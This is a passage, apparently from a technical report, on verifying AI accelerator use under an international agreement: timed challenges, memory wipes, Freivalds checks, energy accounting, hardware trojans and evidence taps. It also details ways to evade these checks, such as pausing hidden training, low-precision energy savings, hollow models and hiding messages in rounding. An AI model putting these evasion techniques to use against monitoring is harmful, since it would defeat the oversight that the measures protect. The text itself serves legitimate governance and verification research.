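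A sensor that is accurate on average can also miss short events. The optimizer update in the earlier example lasts 37 milliseconds. A sensor that takes one reading a second would miss most updates, or average them out if each reading covers a longer period. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works because it uses other evidence, such as slower rhythms and changes in memory use.

The smart plug also detected activity that the GPU's counters could not. Some disguises kept the CPU busy, which raised the power draw of the rest of the computer to 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. Without the plug, State B would have missed this clue even if all the GPU's readings were true.

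Deliberately false readings are a harder problem because the chip's signatures on them are still valid. State B can compare the reported power with measurements from a coil on the supply cable, and a lasting difference would be a reason to investigate. It has no equally direct way to check from outside how busy the chip's processing units are or how much of its memory is in use.

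## Testing the accelerator with timed challenges and spot checks

State B can indirectly measure how busy an accelerator is and how much of its memory is free by giving it extra work. The monitoring module sends a task that State A could not have predicted and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else or lacks enough free memory for the task, the answer comes late. The module can also check samples of the declared work, which takes far less computing power than the accelerator has.

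### Four timed challenges

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built four such challenges and timed them on two NVIDIA GPUs, an H100 and the much smaller T4. They distinguish four situations, according to what the challenger can trust:

- neither the server nor the GPU
- a protected area on the server's CPU, but not the GPU
- a server and a GPU that both run in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode
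- the whole server, but not the GPU

State B is in the first situation, the one Monfared and colleagues focus on. Its module only has to choose the tasks, keep time and check the answers.

The simplest challenge is a hash search. The module sends a random number, and the accelerator has to find a second number that, when hashed with the first, gives a result below a target. It can only do this by trial and error, so if one hash in 8,192 is low enough, it needs 8,192 attempts on average. The module can check the answer with a single hash. The hash function in these tests, Argon2, is designed to need a lot of memory, so the search occupies both the memory and the general-purpose arithmetic units.

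The time each search takes depends heavily on luck, so one late answer is only weak evidence of a slowdown. State B would need about 1,200 answers to detect a 10% slowdown with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real slowdown.

Repeated squaring takes a much more predictable amount of time. The accelerator squares a number, divides the result by a fixed large number, keeps the remainder, and repeats this with the remainder about a million times. For example, starting from 3 and dividing by 77 gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. Each step needs the previous result, so extra hardware does not speed up the chain. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, so State A must not know the factors of the real divisor. One chain would occupy only a small part of a GPU, so Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 at once. The accelerator also returns a short proof, which the module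 can check much faster than it could repeat the squaring.

Unlike these two challenges, the matrix challenge uses the tensor cores, which multiply matrices and do over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. The accelerator turns the module's random number into two matrices, multiplies them and hashes the product, then repeats this with new matrices until a hash falls below the target. On the H100, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns. One multiplication takes 70 trillion operations, which require at least 71 milliseconds at the chip's published 16-bit speed.

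The last challenge tests memory. The module stores a large block of random data in HBM. Later, at a random moment, it requests a hash that the accelerator can compute quickly only if the data are still there.

Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the same GPUs to see how competing work affected the answers.

| Challenge | Part of the chip it occupies | Effect of a language model on the same chip |
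|---|---|---|
| Hash search | general-purpose units and memory | slower with a 2 GB model, slower still with a 9 GB one (T4) |
| Repeated squaring | general-purpose units | slower if the model's software uses the same units (T4) |
| Matrix multiplication | tensor cores | slower the larger the model (H100) |
| Data held in memory | HBM | visibly slower once the model pushes the data out (H100) |

The three arithmetic challenges ran continuously, so they raised the GPU's power draw and competed with the language model for computing time. The memory challenge ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and used hardly any extra power, but it permanently took up a large part of the memory.

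Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. They set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. The competing work was inference, which State A's accelerators are supposed to do. A late answer would therefore show that an accelerator was busy, but not that State A was cheating. The arithmetic challenges would be most useful under an agreement that requires accelerators to be idle.

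State A could also pause hidden training whenever a challenge arrived. A one-second challenge every minute would take up less than 2% of the training run's time. Continuous challenges would prevent this, but they would interfere with the declared work.

### Filling the memory

Pausing helps State A much less against a memory challenge, because a paused training run still takes up memory. State A would have to move the run out of HBM before it could answer.

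Monfared and colleagues tested this with 60 gigabytes of challenge data on an H100. In 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's ordinary memory than when they were in HBM. The two sets of response times did not overlap. A language model with 72 billion weights was too large for the H100's memory and pushed part of the challenge data out, which delayed the answer. Smaller models had less effect.

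The newer H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM. Suppose State A declares that one of its H200s is serving a model that takes up 60 gigabytes, plus 20 for users' conversations. The module fills another 60 gigabytes with random data, which it can generate from a secret key, so it needs to store only the key. That leaves 1 gigabyte free. Training the 4-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes 64 gigabytes, so it does not fit. At 16 bytes per weight, the free gigabyte is enough to train a model with about 60 million weights.

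State A could still free some memory. If it stopped serving users, it could use the 20 gigabytes set aside for conversations to train a model with about 1.3 billion weights, but it would have no answers to show from that period. It could also move a little of the challenge data to the server's memory. A delay of 350 milliseconds for 60 gigabytes is about 6 milliseconds per gigabyte, so moving 3 gigabytes would delay the answer by only about 18 milliseconds. Whether State B would notice depends on how much the timing normally varies, and it varies less for a module beside the accelerator than for a challenger across the internet.

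A more serious problem is that a different accelerator could answer the challenge. Monfared and colleagues propose tying each answer to the rounding errors of a particular GPU model, which would expose a substitute of another model. It would not expose a substitute of the same model, however, and State A has 100,000 accelerators. State B could give each accelerator different data and challenge them all at once. An H200 can hold at most two 60-gigabyte blocks, and it would take about twice as long to process both as to process one.

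The block takes up 60 gigabytes of HBM that an operator would normally use to serve more users at once, so State A would want some of it back at busy times. The module would then have to release part of the block and refill it later.

### Wiping everything

If State A can pause its declared work for a while, State B can go further and test all of the accelerator's memory with a method called a proof of secure erasure. The accelerator fills its memory with data that the module specifies, which also erases any half-trained model that State A has hidden there. The module then requests the contents of random locations, with a short time limit. The blog post *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports early experiments with this method by the company Amodo Design, using H200s.

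A rack can have about 500 terabytes of memory and disks to fill, and sending that much data over a single 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo's engineers therefore have the hardware generate the data from a short starting value. But State A could then keep only the starting value, use the memory for something else, and recompute each number on request.

To prevent this, every number is a hash of several earlier ones, and the module requests only numbers that would take longer to recompute than the time limit. In the experiments, the limit was 1 millisecond. The server's CPU could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the module requested only numbers that needed at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

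Most of the hashes are only intermediate steps. In one calculation, filling about 140 gigabytes, roughly the memory of one H200, took 9.1 trillion hashes to produce 4.4 billion usable numbers, which would have taken the CPU about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks made this much faster, and samdorey estimates 43 minutes for a server tray with NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Wiping the tray's 15 terabytes of disks as well could take more than a day, because disks write slowly. State B would have to wipe connected devices at the same time, or State A could move its data between them.

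A weekly wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 0.4% of State A's computing time. A hidden training run would have to start again every week, unless State A could save the weights on a disk or send them out of the building. DeepSeek-V3's training took 56 days, so weekly restarts would be a substantial obstacle. But wiping the disks too would take up at least 14% of the computing time. The operating system and drivers would also keep up to about 1 gigabyte from being wiped, enough to store a model with 500 million weights at two bytes each.

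Ruling out other work is much harder while the accelerator keeps running. The forum post *notes on software based compute usage verification* looks for a protocol that would prove a GPU is doing very little besides one permitted computation. For a GPU that should be idle, it proposes filling the memory and sending queries so often that the GPU has no time for anything else. For a GPU that should be running inference, it sketches a method that relies on scrambling programs, which would add an enormous amount of computation. The post also warns that State A could move data or work to the CPU and disks, and that the document itself probably contains major errors.

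### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

The module can also check whether the accelerator's results are correct. Repeating a calculation normally takes as much work as the original, but in 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a faster way to check matrix products.

Suppose the accelerator returns a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. The module picks a vector r, a column of random zeros and ones, and checks whether

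A × (B × r) = C × r

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) but the returned matrix times r is (41, 94), so the module rejects the result. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43), because the column with the error is multiplied by zero. Two of the four possible vectors of zeros and ones reveal the error.

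Each round catches a wrong product with a probability of at least 1/2. If a number in C is wrong, changing the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. A wrong product therefore passes k rounds, each with a fresh vector, with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million.

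Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and each round of the test takes about 6n². With n = 32,768, the multiplication takes 70 trillion operations and 20 rounds of the test take 129 billion, or 0.2% as many.

The saving in time is smaller. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports tests on an H100 in which ten rounds took 0.48% as long as the multiplication at this size. The figure was 8.1% for n = 4,096 and 185% for n = 1,024, where checking took longer than multiplying. The test does few calculations for each number it reads, so memory speed is the bottleneck.

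Data transfer would limit a separate module even more. At two bytes per number, the three large matrices take 6.4 gigabytes. Sending them over PCIe takes 50 milliseconds, not much less than the 71 milliseconds the accelerator needs for the multiplication. The module could therefore check only a sample of the accelerator's work.

The test also saves no computation when the accelerator multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as *Maverick* (2026) points out. An accelerator does this when it generates text for one user at a time. If it serves hundreds of users together, their vectors form a matrix and the test saves computation again.

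The accelerator must not know the random vector r before it returns the claimed product C. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) constructed a product whose error was half as large as the correct result, yet it passed the check because they knew the vectors in advance. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) solves this by having a trusted module store the claimed product where the GPU cannot change it, and only then choose secret vectors.

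### Rounding errors

Freivalds' test assumes exact arithmetic, so the rounding differences that complicate recomputation affect it too, and the two sides of its equation will rarely match exactly. *TAO* (2025) points out that even two honest runs on the same GPU can give slightly different results.

One remedy is to convert all the numbers to integers so that the arithmetic is exact. The other is to accept small differences. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets the tolerance for these differences from runs on an honest GPU, and it draws the entries of its random vectors from a bell curve instead of using zeros and ones.

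Alpay and Başaran set their tolerance at three times the largest difference they had measured in correct products. On NVIDIA Blackwell workstation cards, this came to 0.0006 on their scale. One correct 16-bit product differed by 0.0003, and flipping a single bit in it raised the difference to 0.0020, so the test caught the error. It also flagged a product calculated with 8-bit numbers, which differed by 0.0016. Detecting 8-bit calculations would help State B with energy accounting, because State A could otherwise declare 16-bit work, do it with 8-bit numbers, and use the energy it saved for something else.

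State A could still alter the last digits of its results within the tolerance, for example to hide a message in them. State B would also have to measure the tolerance on hardware it trusts, because an accelerator that exaggerated its rounding errors during calibration would get a looser limit.

### A trusted chip that checks an untrusted one

Freivalds' test checks one multiplication at a time. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) presents Zebra, a design for a pair of chips that can check a whole computation. (An ASIC is a chip built for one task.) Zebra is meant for governments and companies that design their own chips but have to use a foreign factory to make them. The untrusted factory makes a fast chip that does the work and proves that the result is correct. A trusted factory with much older technology makes a second chip that checks the proof.

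The computation must consist of layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip starts with the claimed output and sends the untrusted chip random challenges that reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check itself. The answers must agree with each other, with the input and with the output. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations, the probability that a wrong result passes is less than one in a quadrillion, however powerful the untrusted chip is.

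The practical results are less impressive. Wahby and colleagues compared Zebra with a trusted chip that does the computation itself. Using simulations and cost models, they found that Zebra does better only if the trusted factory is more than a decade behind the untrusted one and the computation involves tens of thousands of operations. In the best cases, Zebra did two to three times better with a 350-nanometre trusted chip and a 7-nanometre untrusted one. Even where Zebra only matched the trusted chip, it used orders of magnitude more resources than running the untrusted chip without any proof. In one example, the trusted chip's calculations used about 270 times as much energy as the untrusted chip's.

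Zebra would also have to change a lot to suit State B. It works with exact integers, not the rounded numbers that AI accelerators use. Its trusted chip needs data prepared in advance, which the operator receives periodically on a hard drive. Wahby and colleagues assume that the untrusted chip can communicate only with the trusted one, but an AI accelerator has to exchange data with thousands of others.

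State B could accept weaker evidence that is much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the prover commits to all the intermediate results of computing an answer, then reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. Producing such a proof takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. But the protocol's security depends on statistical differences between the intermediate results of different models, so it is better suited to detecting a substituted model than a small change to one number.

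### How many records to recompute

State B can recompute a random sample of the records State A has committed to, as with the hashes from the network gateway. The same detection formula sets the sample size. If a share p of the records is false, k checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of false records | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
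| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Suppose State A uses 2,000 of its 100,000 accelerators for hidden training and invents records of inference for them. If every accelerator reports the same number of records, 2% are false, and State B needs 149 checks.

By the same formula, if State B finds no mismatch in k checks, it can be 95% confident that the share of false records is below about 3/k. With 3,000 checks, that is 0.1%.

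However, a small share of the records can represent a large share of the computation. If State A records millions of short answers correctly and invents a few very long ones, State B will probably miss the invented ones. State B should therefore make each record's chance of being picked proportional to the amount of computation State A claims for it.

State B can sample a declared training run in a similar way, using the hashed memory snapshots that Petrie and Aarne propose. In an audit, State A has to produce snapshots that match the hashes, and the code and training data that produce each snapshot from the one before. State B could then rerun a few of the intervals between snapshots instead of the whole run.

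### Other work on the same chip

State A could pass all of these checks on its results and still train a forbidden model. If the H100 from the energy example does 500 trillion operations per second of declared inference, its published speed leaves room for another 489 trillion. Neither Freivalds' test nor recomputation would reveal these extra operations, because State A would not submit their results for checking. State B would still need compute accounting to find them.

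In principle, the module could use up the spare capacity by giving the H100 matrix challenges that total 489 trillion operations per second. At 0.64 picojoules per operation, these would take about 313 watts per accelerator, or 31 megawatts for all 100,000. Real programs rarely reach the chip's published speed, so State B would have to accept a somewhat lower speed, and State A could use the difference. If the manufacturer had added circuits unknown to State B, the accelerator could answer every challenge on time and still have capacity left for training.

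## What a trojaned accelerator could and could not fake

A manufacturer that hides a circuit in the accelerator may be helping State A to cheat, trying to harm State A, or working for State B, and it would want a different trojan in each case.

### Whose trojan it is

A manufacturer that helps State A would want forbidden work to look like declared work. It can find out what State A will declare, and it can test its chips against every detector that State B has published. State A also owns the building and writes the software, so nobody on site has a reason to report anything odd. This is the worst case for State B, and the case where it can rely least on the accelerator's own evidence.

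A manufacturer hostile to State A has a much easier task if it only wants to make State A look guilty. Kimpson and colleagues use a one-sided energy test because hidden work can only increase energy use, so a chip that wastes electricity looks as if it is hiding work. In the earlier example, an H100 drew 492 watts, and State B could not rule out hidden work equal to 16% of the chip's capacity. If a trojan wasted another 60 watts, that figure would rise to 26%, although State A had done nothing wrong. A third country that wanted the agreement to collapse might have a motive to plant such a trojan. State A would at least want to help find the cause, for instance by letting State B's engineers remove and test suspect accelerators.

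A hostile manufacturer could also steal data from State A. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) produced a working chip with trojans that leaked its encryption keys through its power draw. State B could receive such a leak through the coil it already has on the supply cable.

Filtering out everything above 20 kHz, as State A might insist on, would not prevent such a leak. A signal below 20 kHz can carry up to 40,000 independent values per second. At one bit per value, a 256-bit key would leak in less than 7 milliseconds. A 1-terabyte model would take over six years to leak from one accelerator, but only 33 minutes if 100,000 accelerators each leaked a different part. A real leak would probably be much slower, because the accelerator's normal work would drown out much of the signal. Still, State A has good reason to demand that the raw recordings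 never leave the module.

If the manufacturer is allied with State B, State B can trust signed telemetry more, since the manufacturer has no reason to falsify it in State A's favour. State A would instead worry about secret reporting and remote shutdown. Because of this worry, Petrie and Aarne require that even their own monitoring module contain no backdoors for surveillance or control. State B would also find it hard to use evidence from its ally's chip in public, because State A could claim that the manufacturer had invented it.

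If neither state makes its own accelerators, both may suspect the same chip for opposite reasons.

### Trojans that inspectors would miss

Inspecting a sample of chips would catch some trojans. Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple logical operation. Earlier researchers had planted differences between four chips and their blueprints by exchanging some of these cells. The chips were made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse electron-microscope images of the chips, and it found every exchange.

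But in all four processes, they also found pairs of cells that look the same in the images even though they do different things. In most pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. By swapping such cells in the design of a small open-source processor, they created a backdoor that inspectors with images of this kind would not notice. The backdoor gives an ordinary program privileges it should not have.

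The 28-nanometre process was markedly worse than the older ones, and an H100 comes from a 4-nanometre-class process, far finer than any of the four. The problem also affects the trusted interposer described earlier, because the 65- and 90-nanometre processes proposed for it had such pairs too. Designers can avoid it by leaving out the ambiguous cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have very little effect on area or speed. The two states could require this of a monitoring module that they commission together, but they could not rely on it in an accelerator whose designer is the suspect.

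An attacker with more control over the factory could insert a trojan without swapping any cells. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts, and altering only the dopants can change what a circuit does without changing its layout. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls such trojans nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues are slightly more hopeful because special imaging methods can make dopants visible, but they expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult. They study only swapped cells, and accept that no practical defence exists against an attacker who can change anything.

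State B could instead look for the trojan's own power draw. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) notes that even a dormant trojan may leave a faint trace in a chip's power draw, but that noise and ordinary differences between chips can mask it. An attacker can also mask it deliberately. In *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace*, Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani (2024) added a little circuitry to chips with trojans. A detector that had recognised 92% to 100% of the trojans from their power draw then missed all of them. The extra circuitry drew at most 2 milliwatts. An H100 can draw 350,000 times as much, so State B would have little hope of noticing a trojan that small by measuring power at the supply cable.

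Finding a trojan would not solve the problem either. Cankaya and colleagues point out that nobody can patch malicious hardware after installation, so State A would have to replace the chips. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust. State B therefore has to assume that a suspect manufacturer's accelerators may contain trojans, and work out what those trojans could do.

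### Two questions for every signal

For any signal, State B can ask whether the accelerator could produce it without doing the declared work, and whether the accelerator could do hidden work without changing the signal. If both are possible, the signal is nearly worthless against a manufacturer that is helping State A.

| Signal | Could the chip produce it without the declared work? | Could the chip do hidden work without changing it? |
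|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Yes, it can report any number | Yes |
| Memory contents read over PCIe | Yes, it can send other data | Yes |
| Traffic on the memory wires, recorded by an independent monitor | Partly, with pointless requests | Only if the work stays on the die or shares the declared work's reads |
| Traffic on the outer links | The volume, but not contents that State B can recompute | Yes, if the work stays within a group of chips behind the taps |
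| Power pattern | Probably, by burning extra power | Possibly, at reduced speed |
| Total energy | Yes, by wasting power | Only if it saves the same energy elsewhere |
| Challenge answers | No, unless another chip helps | Yes, if it has capacity left over |

Signing the telemetry does not change its row in the table, because a manufacturer that helps State A could deliberately leak a chip's secret numbers or misuse its certification keys. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that either would break the chain of trust. Gargiulo and Kulp add that no improvement to the classifier would help against forged or replayed readings.

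The memory rows differ because the accelerator itself answers a PCIe read, whereas a monitor on the wires records requests that the accelerator needs for its own work. The accelerator could still deceive such a monitor in some ways. Williams and colleagues describe how a malicious chiplet could learn what its neighbours are doing by timing how long shared connections take to respond. The chiplet sends no forbidden requests, so a monitor that checks each request separately would find nothing wrong.

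State A can send as much meaningless traffic as it likes over the outer links. But if it labels that traffic as the gradients of a declared training step, State B can rerun the step and find that the numbers don't match. A trojan can't prevent this, because the comparison takes place on other hardware, after State A has committed to the data. A trojan can only help State A keep hidden work away from the taps.

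The weak point of challenges is spare capacity. A manufacturer could help State A by supplying chips faster than their published specifications. State B would then set its challenges for the published speed, and the accelerator would finish them with time to spare.

### Imitating a power pattern

The answers about power patterns rest on the least evidence. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether altered circuits in an AI accelerator can imitate the external power fingerprint of a different workload. In both coil studies, the disguises were software changes on an ordinary H200. The nearest precedents are the chips studied by Perez and Pagliarini and by Omidi and colleagues, which show that a circuit can be designed to shape its power draw. But both involved small encryption circuits, and neither had to make training that draws hundreds of watts look like inference.

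Filling dips in power draw is much easier than the other half of the imitation, because a chip can do extra calculations and discard the results. The optimizer update in the earlier example causes a dip of at least 37 milliseconds. If a training step takes one second and the chip burns an extra 300 watts during each dip, its average power rises by only 11 watts. State B might not detect this with its energy meter, since 11 watts is well within the uncertainty about idle power that Kimpson and colleagues found on an A100.

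Removing a peak is harder. Suppose training draws 650 watts, the declared work is token generation at 400 watts, and the chip idles at 70 watts. If each operation still takes the same energy, the chip can train at no more than 57% of its normal speed without exceeding 400 watts. It would then have no power left to generate the tokens that State A declared, and State B would notice they were missing when it asked for records to recompute. If the chip also generated those tokens, it would have to train even more slowly.

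So a trojan could probably hide the rhythm of training but would have more trouble hiding a large amount of training. An experiment would be stronger evidence than this argument. Gargiulo and Kulp write that evading an external sensor requires substantially changing how a workload runs. Their results support this for software, but a manufacturer would have options that a programmer lacks.

### The energy that hidden work needs

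An accelerator can report any wattage and waste as much electricity as its cooling system can handle, but it cannot do a calculation with less energy than its circuits need. This is the most useful asymmetry State B has, because it holds for trojaned and honest chips alike and the meter that relies on it is outside the chip.

State B has to know how much energy the circuits need. Kimpson and colleagues stress that declarations and reruns can narrow the estimate for declared work but not for hidden work, because State A chooses the hidden work's format and data in secret. They repeated their measurements on three more A100s and got the same values to within 2% to 3%. This suggests that ordinary variation between chips is small, but the measurements don't show how an altered chip would behave.

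State B could measure State A's own accelerators, but a trojan might waste power during the test. State B would then set its minimum energy figure too high and underestimate hidden work from then on. A trojan that can only waste energy could still cheat this way, because it could stop wasting energy after the test while State B kept using the inflated figure.

In the H100 example, 104 watts remain unexplained if every operation takes 0.64 picojoules. That is enough power for hidden work equal to 16% of the chip's capacity. If a hidden circuit needs half as much energy per operation, the hidden work could reach 33%. If the chip is also altered to do its declared work with half the energy, it could reach 83%, equivalent to the work of 83,000 H100s across State A's data centre.

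A factor of two is plausible, given how quickly successive generations of chips have improved. But a hidden circuit on the same die comes from the same manufacturing process as the rest of the chip, so it cannot have smaller transistors. A trojan that falsifies a reading may need only a few cells, whereas one that adds a third to an H100's computing power would need a large block of arithmetic units. State B's engineers would be much more likely to find such a block in a sample chip than to find a few swapped cells, although they would still have to work out what it was for. State A could avoid the extra block by running hidden work on the ordinary units, but those units would then have less time for declared work.

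Stored energy is a smaller worry. A battery or capacitor behind the meter can change when the accelerator appears to use energy, but it has to be charged, and the meter records the charging. It helps State A hide work only if it was already charged when monitoring began. To supply 104 watts for the 56 days of DeepSeek-V3's training, a battery would have to hold about 140 kilowatt-hours per accelerator, more than the battery of a typical electric car. A chip package has room for very little energy storage. One joule would run a 100-watt circuit for a hundredth of a second. Storage of that size might blur a power fingerprint, but it would make no difference to a daily total.

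Saving energy on the declared work is a more serious problem, and State A can do it without a trojan. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated this on an ordinary A100 with pairs of ten-second runs. Both runs in a pair contained the same number of declared 16-bit matrix multiplications. The honest run used numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply, while the cheating run used numbers that take little and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work. In one set of eight repeats, the average energy of the two kinds of run differed by only 0.9%, although the cheating runs hid work equal to 19% of the chip's capacity. The largest hidden load to pass the test, the 41% mentioned earlier, passed narrowly.

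State B can respond by rerunning the declared work with the actual numbers to measure how much energy it uses on State B's own hardware. If an altered accelerator does the same work with 20% less energy, State A gains 64 watts in the H100 example, which is enough to hide another 10% of the chip's capacity. State A could also declare work that only appears to need a lot of energy. Kimpson and colleagues cite an attack in which a "hollow" model, with weights that make the calculation trivial, passes a cryptographic proof of inference with very little computation. The proof is valid, but State B would allow far more energy for that work than the accelerator used.

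The asymmetry still holds, but State B cannot calculate a reliable limit from it without assuming something about circuits it has never seen. An altered chip could exceed even the 116% that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for a genuine A100.

### Whether the small trusted module is pointless

If the module reports that an accelerator did only inference, but bases this on readings the accelerator could have altered, then the accelerator is part of the trusted computing base. The report could be false even if State B inspected the module carefully and the module works correctly.

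Williams and colleagues object to security chiplets on similar grounds. Such a chiplet receives only the data that the network inside the package passes to it, and a malicious neighbouring component can try to act where the chiplet isn't monitoring. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) examines processors with protected areas that can attest to the software they run, and considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware their biggest problem. Kimpson and colleagues make a similar complaint about timed challenges, which run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

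Even the energy limit depends on how efficient the suspect chip is. On this view, State B has put a great deal of effort into the module, the one component that was never the problem. The module might also do harm if its reassuring reports led State B to stop looking for other evidence.

Defenders of the module reply that State B does not need to know what happens inside the accelerator if it can limit what goes in and what comes out, which is why Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock. The accelerator has to receive electricity through one cable and send results through another. State B can recompute an answer regardless of who made the chip that produced the original, and a trojan cannot alter a hash that State B has already received. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to limit how much hidden data the results can carry without requiring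 either side to trust the other's hardware. Cankaya goes further and argues that, with the network gateway described earlier, the two states need no mutually trusted chip.

To check State A's work by recomputing it exactly, State B needs the same type of accelerator that State A uses, so it would be checking one suspect chip with another. Cankaya therefore proposes isolating the second machine and giving it only the declared inputs. Even if it contains the same trojan, it cannot access the results of hidden work in State A's data centre, so it cannot reproduce an answer in which State A has concealed them. State B also reruns the work on a device of its own. That device's results will not match the original bit for bit, but they should be close enough to expose a gross falsehood.

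The module's defenders have the better argument about outputs. State B can check outputs without trusting the accelerator's reports, and for that it needs a small module that records them faithfully. These checks were designed for an untrusted accelerator, so distrusting the accelerator is no reason to call the module pointless.

The argument is much weaker for the hidden work itself. Cankaya concedes that the gateway stops the results of such work from leaving but does not stop the work. State A could also disguise its instructions as ordinary prompts, because nobody has a good way to rewrite users' prompts in real time without sometimes changing their meaning. Once the instructions are inside, State B has to rely on energy, challenges and physical fingerprints, and a manufacturer that helps State A can weaken all three.

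How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If the aim is to keep State A from using or selling a forbidden model while the agreement lasts, controlling the accelerators' outputs mostly achieves that, even if every accelerator has a trojan. If the agreement forbids the training itself, State B also needs to know what the accelerators computed, and for that it still depends partly on their manufacturer.

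## Combining the measurements and protecting the sensors

No single measurement would satisfy State B, but several together can make up for each other's gaps. For example, the energy limit on hidden work holds only if recomputation confirms that the declared work took place, and if guards, seals and inspections protect the meter. Recomputation in turn requires a tap that records the traffic before State A knows which answers State B will check.

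### One day in one cluster

The unit of 256 H100s from the earlier example serves a chatbot and generates 385,000 tokens per second. Suppose each accelerator draws 400 watts when serving and 70 when idle, and State B knows to within 5%, from reruns, how much energy the declared work should take. On a day when the unit runs only the declared work, it produces 33 billion tokens and uses 2.46 megawatt-hours.

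One night, State A trains a forbidden model on all 256 accelerators from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. It limits them to 400 watts, so they train at just over half speed. To fill the gap in the traffic, it sends ready-made text to fake users and declares that text as the chatbot's answers.

The tap records the usual amount of traffic and the meter shows the usual 2.46 megawatt-hours, so neither reveals the deception. But a quarter of the day's records are false, because the declared model would not have produced the text in them. If State B reruns 11 records chosen at random, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If it reruns 50, the chance of missing the deception is less than one in a million.

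State A might resend real conversations that the model produced last month. State B can prevent this by making the random seed for each answer depend on a number that neither state can choose. Most old answers would then not match their new seeds.

The next night, State A trains during the same hours but declares the accelerators idle. Every record is true this time, so State B could rerun all of them without finding a mismatch. The gradients stay inside the unit, so the tap records nothing unusual. But 18 hours of serving and 6 of idling should take only 1.95 megawatt-hours, and the meter shows 2.46, an excess of 26%, which is far more than the 5% uncertainty.

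On the third night, State A serves its real users and also does a little hidden training, keeping the extra energy below 5%. At 0.64 picojoules per operation, that allows hidden work equal to about 3% of the unit's capacity. The tap, the reruns and the meter all miss it. State B would need a coil on the supply cables or a memory challenge to have a chance of detecting it.

3% of 100,000 accelerators is 3,000, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V3. The 5% uncertainty is also optimistic, because Kimpson and colleagues could not get the limit for an A100 below 34% of capacity using reruns alone.

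### A complete design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) presents the fullest design so far for combining such checks. The design separates capturing evidence from evaluating it because the two jobs need very different hardware.

The taps that capture data have to be simple. Like the gateway described earlier, they hash everything that enters or leaves a group of accelerators, and State A keeps the original data. Their logic is fixed in hardware, so they have no software to attack. They process all data the same way, whether it belongs to a prompt, a model file or an administrator's login. They do not send timestamps, because the last digits could carry a hidden message. Both states instead record the time when a hash arrives.

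Evaluation is complicated, so it takes place in a sealed room inside State A's data centre. State A, State B and a third party each supply a computer they trust, and the three computers use different hardware and software. When State B challenges a hash, all three computers receive the same data. Each one checks the data against the hash, reruns the work and decides whether it was allowed. The result leaves the room only if all three agree, and it is as short as possible.

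Rerunning a large model takes a fast accelerator, which is too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each party therefore puts a small processor in charge of its accelerator. This processor gives the accelerator the declared inputs, withholds the claimed result and compares the results itself. A compromised accelerator then has no access to the answer it would have to fake. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small chip checks all output from an ordinary processor before releasing it. Its design takes only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

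A challenge can fail in three ways:

- If State A cannot produce data that match the hash, it has failed the check outright.
- If the rerun gives a different result, the cause may be cheating, a wrong entry in State A's records or a technical fault, and the states have to investigate.
- If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the states investigate the disagreement.

As in the gateway, the only parts that both states have to trust are optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures, none of which contain logic. Either state can take one of these parts to a laboratory, and a technician can replace it immediately.

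Exact reruns also help with compute accounting. They show how many requests an accelerator processed together, so State B can calculate how much of the accelerator's time and memory the declared work needed.

State B can also repeat an evaluation years later with better software if State A is required to keep the data, so a cheater would have to anticipate methods that do not exist yet. Cankaya leaves several practical problems open, including how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic could be explained by reruns.

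### Ways around the sensors

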